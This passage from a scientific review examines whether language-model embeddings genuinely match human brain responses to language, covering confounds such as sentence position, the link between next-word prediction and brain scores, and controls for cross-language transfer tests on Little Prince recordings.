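Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that some networks predicted brain responses fairly well before any training, and suggested that the design of the network is itself brain-like. The reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues traced the effect to sentence length and position in the passage, which the design encodes even without training. One step in each layer turns values that average zero into values with a positive average, so when researchers add up the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, the sum grows with the number of words. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector for each position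 in the text, which gives sentences at the same point in a passage similar embeddings even when the weights are random. Length and position accounted for 98 percent of what the untrained network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

An untrained multilingual network with the same design would encode the length and position of a Chinese sentence in the same way as those of an English one. Weights fitted to English readers' brain responses could then predict those of Chinese readers to some extent, although the network had learned neither language.

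In their 2026 study, Hadidi and colleagues tested 45 models. Once they held out whole passages, causal models no longer did consistently better than masked ones. Among models that use context, how well a model predicted the next word no longer correlated significantly with its brain score in any of the three datasets. Part of the causal models' earlier advantage came from representing each sentence by its last token, which is always a full stop. With the last token, 51 percent of comparisons between a causal and a masked model significantly favoured the causal one, compared with fewer than 10 percent when the researchers averaged or summed the tokens.

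The study also weakens the experiment by Kauf and colleagues with reversed and shortened sentences, which used the same reading data and random splits. In these recordings, position and word rate accounted for about 55 percent of what static word embeddings explained and over 80 percent of what sentence-structure features explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that this dataset is poorly suited to deciding whether word meaning or grammar drives the match. The results of Yang and colleagues do not depend on it, since they compared static and contextual embeddings on the Little Prince recordings.

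### Replies to the reanalysis

Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in June 2025 and agreed that random splits had undermined the results in question, but warned in *Open reviews* that readers might take the correction as a criticism of all encoding models. Most laboratories, including Nastase's own collaborators, hold out continuous stretches of the recording for testing. Hadidi and colleagues later counted 28 encoding studies that used other datasets and found that one used random splits.

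Nastase's second objection is that data from five or ten people reading short, isolated texts can reveal little about how well a language model uses context. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores appears in larger or longer recordings. Caucheteux and King found it in about 100 people with each recording method, and Antonello and Huth found it in five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. So the failure to find the link in Schrimpf's data does not show that it is absent elsewhere.

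The choice of voxels may also matter. The reanalysis kept only voxels that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words in a localizer. Nastase suspects that this selects voxels whose activity is high throughout a sentence, while an encoding model needs activity that varies from one sentence to the next. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that position and word rate could have an advantage in such voxels, though other work finds that activity in these areas varies reliably between sentences. They also point out that noisy data and small samples hurt a model with 1,600 columns more than one with five. The 10 and 2 percent left for GPT-2 XL may therefore be too low.

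The published reanalysis is worded more cautiously than the preprint. In the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, the researchers attributed the interesting connections in the three datasets "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. In the published abstract, they attribute some apparent alignment to these problems and write that many studies avoid them.

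Other evidence supports the defenders on a narrower point, that having many dimensions is not enough for a model to match fMRI responses. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match survives a reduction in the number of dimensions and appears only for models trained on human language. But these models also represent single words differently from other models, so the match could reflect word meaning or something more elaborate.

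The replies show that random splits did not mislead most of the field, but they do less to settle the question of position. In 2023, Antonello and Huth's group found that brain responses change with position during the first 100 seconds of a story, and left that part out of their tests. Hadidi and colleagues saw the same effect in their data and suggest that it may be common in recordings of people listening to stories. Each run of *The Little Prince* lasts about ten minutes, so 100 seconds would be about a sixth of each run. The three versions of the book are split at the same points, so a response to the start of a run would recur in English, Chinese and French listeners. Zada and colleagues removed the effects of six other properties, including sentence length and word rate, but not position in the run.

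### Shared features or a shared objective

Even without these confounds, a high brain score would not show why the model matches the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that language models and brains both predict the next word. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that next-word prediction is just one of many ways to discover language features useful for almost any task, including predicting brain activity.

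Antonello and Huth took 97 sets of features from word embeddings, language models, translation models and systems that label parts of speech or names, and fitted encoding models with each. A set's accuracy at predicting the next word correlated with its brain score at 0.847, much as Schrimpf's group had found. Antonello and Huth then measured how general each set was. They compressed each set to 20 dimensions and compared how well the compressed sets reconstructed the other sets. A set that often did better than the others got a high generality score. This score correlated with brain scores at 0.864, which is not significantly different from 0.847.

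In their third comparison, they measured how well each set could reconstruct the internal features of a system that translates English into German, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.780. The reasoning that led from next-word prediction to a predictive brain would then lead to the deliberately absurd conclusion that English speakers understand English by translating it into German, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. A better explanation is that predicting the next word, reconstructing the translation features and predicting brain activity all depend on the same underlying information about language.

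They also compared layers within GPT-2. If the brain represented predictions of the next word, the last layer, which predicts it best, should explain variance in some voxels that other layers do not. In the small GPT-2, variance partitioning showed that the last of the twelve layers explained no significant variance beyond what the ninth explained, while the ninth explained some that the last did not.

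Antonello and Huth do not claim to refute predictive theories of the brain. The brain might predict ideas instead of words, or predict on a scale that fMRI cannot detect. Their own account has the same weakness as the one they criticise, because the evidence for it is also a correlation, and many of the 97 sets are layers of the same few models. They acknowledge this weakness in the three correlations.

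The argument makes cross-language transfer easier to understand. A model trained to predict the next word in English and one trained to do so in Chinese have the same objective, but that alone is no reason for their embeddings to match. They would match if both models had learned features such as people, places and past events, which help to predict words in either language. This account fits De Varda and colleagues' finding that transfer to a new language depended on how well a model aligned translations, and no longer on how well it predicted the next word.

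In 2022, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues found that a word's embedding helps predict brain activity before the listener hears the word, which seemed to be more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes an analysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues, who replaced the brain with two systems that cannot predict. One represents only the current word, by a random embedding, and the other represents only the current sound. Both showed the same apparent anticipation, because neighbouring words depend on each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so information about one word is also information about the next. The usual correction, which removes from each embedding the part that can be predicted from the previous word, did not solve the problem. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction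 in the brain*, reached a similar conclusion from magnetoencephalography and electrode recordings, though the journal's editors judged their evidence incomplete.

### Whether regression can pick out the right model

Researchers can use simulation to test whether a model that works like the brain would get the highest score. They generate the "brain" data from one of the models under comparison, so they know which model is correct.

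Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System identification of neural systems*, replaced recordings of the visual system with the activity of artificial networks and ran the usual regressions. The network that had produced the data did not always predict it best. For data from some layers of ResNet18, the best predictor was CORnet-S, a different type of network with recurrent connections. The simulated data contained no noise, so identifying the right network from real recordings should be harder.

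In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether they could identify which model had generated a set of answers when those answers were as noisy as people's. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They first fitted a linear map from each model to the judgments, then used one model at a time to generate artificial answers that were as variable as people's. Finally, they compared how well all 20 models, including the true source, predicted these answers, fitting a new linear map for each. Chance accuracy was 5 percent. The true source predicted best in fewer than half of the simulations with 100,000 answers, and in fewer than 80 percent even with 4.2 million.

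The errors were systematic. One model, a version of CLIP trained on pictures and their captions, often won on data that another model had produced. Giving every model the same number of columns did not help. The models that lost on data they had produced themselves tended to be those whose pattern of distances the linear map had changed most. A more flexible map helps models predict human responses but makes them harder to tell apart. Avitan and Golan found this trade-off at every level of flexibility they tried.

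They caution that their results concern pictures and choices, and that the problem could be milder or worse for brain recordings. But other work on vision raises a similar concern. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that the ranking of models changes with the measure of similarity, and proposes a different test, in which a model must match each brain region and also reproduce the pattern of similarities between regions.

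In cross-language work, large differences in brain score are more reliable than small ones. The reversal between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 is so large that the regression is unlikely to have caused it. Rankings of 20 multilingual models, or of neighbouring layers, depend on smaller differences and are much less secure.

Deliberately changing a model gives evidence that comparing finished models cannot. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that researchers should perturb language models as biologists perturb laboratory animals. For example, Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity badly, and the models lost linguistic ability. This links the features that predict brain activity to the features that language tasks need, but it does not show that brains and models compute those features by the same steps.

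### Full transfer between mostly different representations

A transfer score can be perfect even when two languages have little in common inside the model. Suppose a sentence's embedding has two coordinates, $s$ and $u$. The coordinate $s$ has variance 1 and is the same for a sentence and its translation. The coordinate $u$ has variance 9, and its values for the English and Chinese versions of a sentence are unrelated. Then 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 percent, of the embedding's variance is specific to one language.

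Now let a voxel respond to $s$ alone, in listeners of both languages, with added noise $e$ of variance 1. With enough data, the regression learns a weight of 1 for $s$ and 0 for $u$. Its score on new English sentences is

$$\mathrm{corr}(s,\; s + e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 2}} \approx 0.71$$

which is also the noise ceiling. When a researcher applies the English weights to the Chinese embeddings, the prediction is again $s$, and the score for Chinese listeners is again 0.71. Prediction transfer and the input swap give the same number. Every design would find that nothing is lost between the languages.

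In contrast, the centred kernel alignment that Zhou and colleagues used to compare separately trained models measures the whole embedding. It would be only 1/82, or 0.012, because the large coordinate $u$ dominates it. Alignment can also be high when predictions fail to transfer between languages. If the shared coordinate had variance 9 and the specific one variance 1, the alignment would be 81/82, or 0.99. A voxel that responded only to the specific coordinate would still score 0.71 within each language, but its English predictions would not correlate with its Chinese responses.

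Real embeddings may well resemble the first case. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) looked for the smallest part of an embedding that predicts brain activity as well as the whole. They fitted an ordinary regression, extracted the few directions in the embedding that contributed most to its predictions, and fitted a new regression on only those directions. Across three datasets of people listening to English, 1 to 3 percent of the original dimensions were enough, or about 20 dimensions on average for the podcast recordings.

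When Paris and Finn instead kept the directions in which the embeddings vary most, they generally needed hundreds to reach the same score. The useful directions were also much the same from person to person, since those learned from some listeners worked for a new one. *Back to the Feature* similarly criticizes the current practice of giving a whole embedding a single score, which doesn't show which dimensions produce it.

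Noisy recordings reveal only the strongest directions, so 20 is better read as the number of shared directions these data can detect than as the total number the brain and the model share. A transfer score still depends on the directions the regression uses. If these are a few percent of the embedding, a high score doesn't test the rest, where English and Chinese could differ without affecting the result.

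### When transfer fails

A low transfer score is hard to interpret for a different reason. We can keep the first version of the example, with English weights of 1 and 0, and change one thing about the Chinese side at a time.

| Change on the Chinese side | English weights | Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recording: the noise has variance 9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Model: the two coordinates are stored in the opposite order | 0 | 0.71 |
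| Brain: the voxel responds to $u/3$ instead of $s$ | 0 | 0.71 |

The scores with Chinese weights also fall when the recording is noisy, so they identify that case. A noise ceiling would identify it too. But the last two rows have identical scores, so the scores can't distinguish them. In one, the Chinese listener's brain responds to exactly the same thing as the English listener's, and the failure lies entirely in how the model stores it. In the other, the model treats the two languages alike, but the listeners' brains respond differently.

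To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine the model without the brain data. A rotation fitted on translated sentences would put the Chinese coordinates back in order and raise the score in the third row to 0.71, but would leave the score in the fourth at zero. The loss that Guo, Wu and Yiu found when they applied English weights for XLM-R to Chinese listeners is ambiguous in the same way.

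In real data, the material can differ as well. Paris and Finn transferred their useful directions between datasets and found that they worked less well than directions learned from the target dataset, but better than the transferred directions of greatest variance. The datasets differed in listeners, stories and recording methods, any of which could explain the loss. To estimate the part due to the stories, Paris and Finn measured how much the directions of greatest variance changed between datasets, which depends only on the text. This change correlated with the loss at 0.58, which makes the text a likely cause. But the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the 184 points behind it come from just six pairings of datasets.

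### One book, three laboratories

Much of the cross-language evidence comes from the same 112 people, recorded for the Little Prince dataset. Zada and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Cui and colleagues; Guo, Wu and Yiu; and both decoding studies by Yi Guo's group all used these recordings. The English recordings also appear in work that does not compare languages. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), for example, combines data from the 49 English listeners with LeBel and colleagues' story recordings and the reading data that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed.

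When several groups analyse the same recordings and agree, they confirm that the result does not depend on one group's choices, but they do not replicate it in new data. If the 35 Chinese listeners were unusually attentive, or the Chinese narrator unusually lively, that would affect the results of every one of these studies. When the groups disagree, the difference must come from the analysis, as with the fourfold gap between two groups' scores for multilingual BERT.

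The data for each language also came from a different laboratory. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of language and laboratory, and that the noise ceiling only partly controls for differences in signal quality. Differences between laboratories should make it harder for English weights to predict brain responses in Chinese or French listeners, so they cannot easily explain why transfer works, but they can explain why it works better for one pair of languages than for another. It is somewhat reassuring that English and French transferred best even though the French group's scanner was a different make from the other two, but the laboratories also differed in other ways.

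Scanning everyone in one place removes the confound between language and scanning site, but it introduces another because the participants tend to share a language. The speakers of many languages whom Malik-Moraleda and colleagues recruited in Boston all knew English, as did Chen's six readers. Avoiding both problems would require at least two laboratories, each scanning native speakers of the same two languages who know little of the other language.

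Using a single book is a separate limit, because testing more listeners doesn't show that a result holds for other stories. The three versions of *The Little Prince* share their chapter breaks, their changes between narration and dialogue, and the order of every event. Any brain response to these shared features will transfer across languages. The best evidence that they don't explain the transfer comes from tests in which the story changes along with the language, such as de Varda and colleagues' use of English reading data to predict listeners in nine other languages.

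### Controls for a transfer test

The problems found in English suggest five controls for a cross-language test. Several studies already use some of them.

| Control | What could look like transfer without it | How to apply it across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous splits | Resemblance between neighbouring scans | Hold out the same whole run in every language |
| Untrained models | Length and position, which even a random network encodes | Repeat the full test with random weights |
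| Nuisance features | Pace of speech, loudness, sentence length, time since the run began | Count only what the embeddings add to these features |
| Equal cross-validation | More data, or a wider search, on one side of the comparison | Match the scans, people, layers and penalties tried |
| Mismatched content | Anything that recurs at the same time in every run | Compare predictions for one passage with responses to another |

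Mismatched content is the most direct control for position in the run. A researcher could correlate the English predictions for run 3 of *The Little Prince* with Chinese responses to run 7, cut to the same length. The nine runs give 72 such pairings. In each, the story differs but the time since the start of the run is the same, so any remaining correlation comes from position or something like it. Shifting a recording in time, which Nastase recommended for the 21-language study, preserves slow variation but moves the start of the run, so it would miss this effect.

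Nuisance features need their own regularization penalty, as in the banded ridge regression that Zada and colleagues used for speech and words. Removing these features can also discard real effects of content or meaning. In the reading data, position may reflect real differences in content, since the passages follow similar patterns. In the electrode data, neural activity builds up over a sentence as its meaning does. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the position effect comes from content or meaning. Reporting the transfer score both with and without the nuisance features would give a range.

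Cross-validating models equally includes giving them equal searches for the best layer. If chance scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 48 independent tries will average about 0.11. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but it still favours the model with more layers. Hadidi and colleagues allowed for this by giving their language-free features 48 settings to match GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. In a transfer test, it is fairest to choose the layer and the penalty using only the training language.

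Controls can also be too severe. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested language models on three sets of English recordings. Each result had to beat the best of a group of controls, including the model's own features shifted in time, random features of the same size and shuffled word order. None of the 146 combined results passed. The tests could detect a signal, because an artificial one passed every stage and the repeated recordings in one dataset predicted each other.

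But only 35 of Jia's 414 prediction scores were above zero before any comparison with the controls. The models in this analysis hardly predicted the recordings, so we can learn little from this result about studies in which they do. The rule is also strict. If a model and eight controls were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the best control would beat the model eight times in nine. One of Jia's controls swaps the labels of a model's layers, and neighbouring layers predict almost equally well, so a good model could lose to its own relabelled layers. A transfer test would be more informative if it reported the difference between the real score and each control separately, since each control tests a different explanation.
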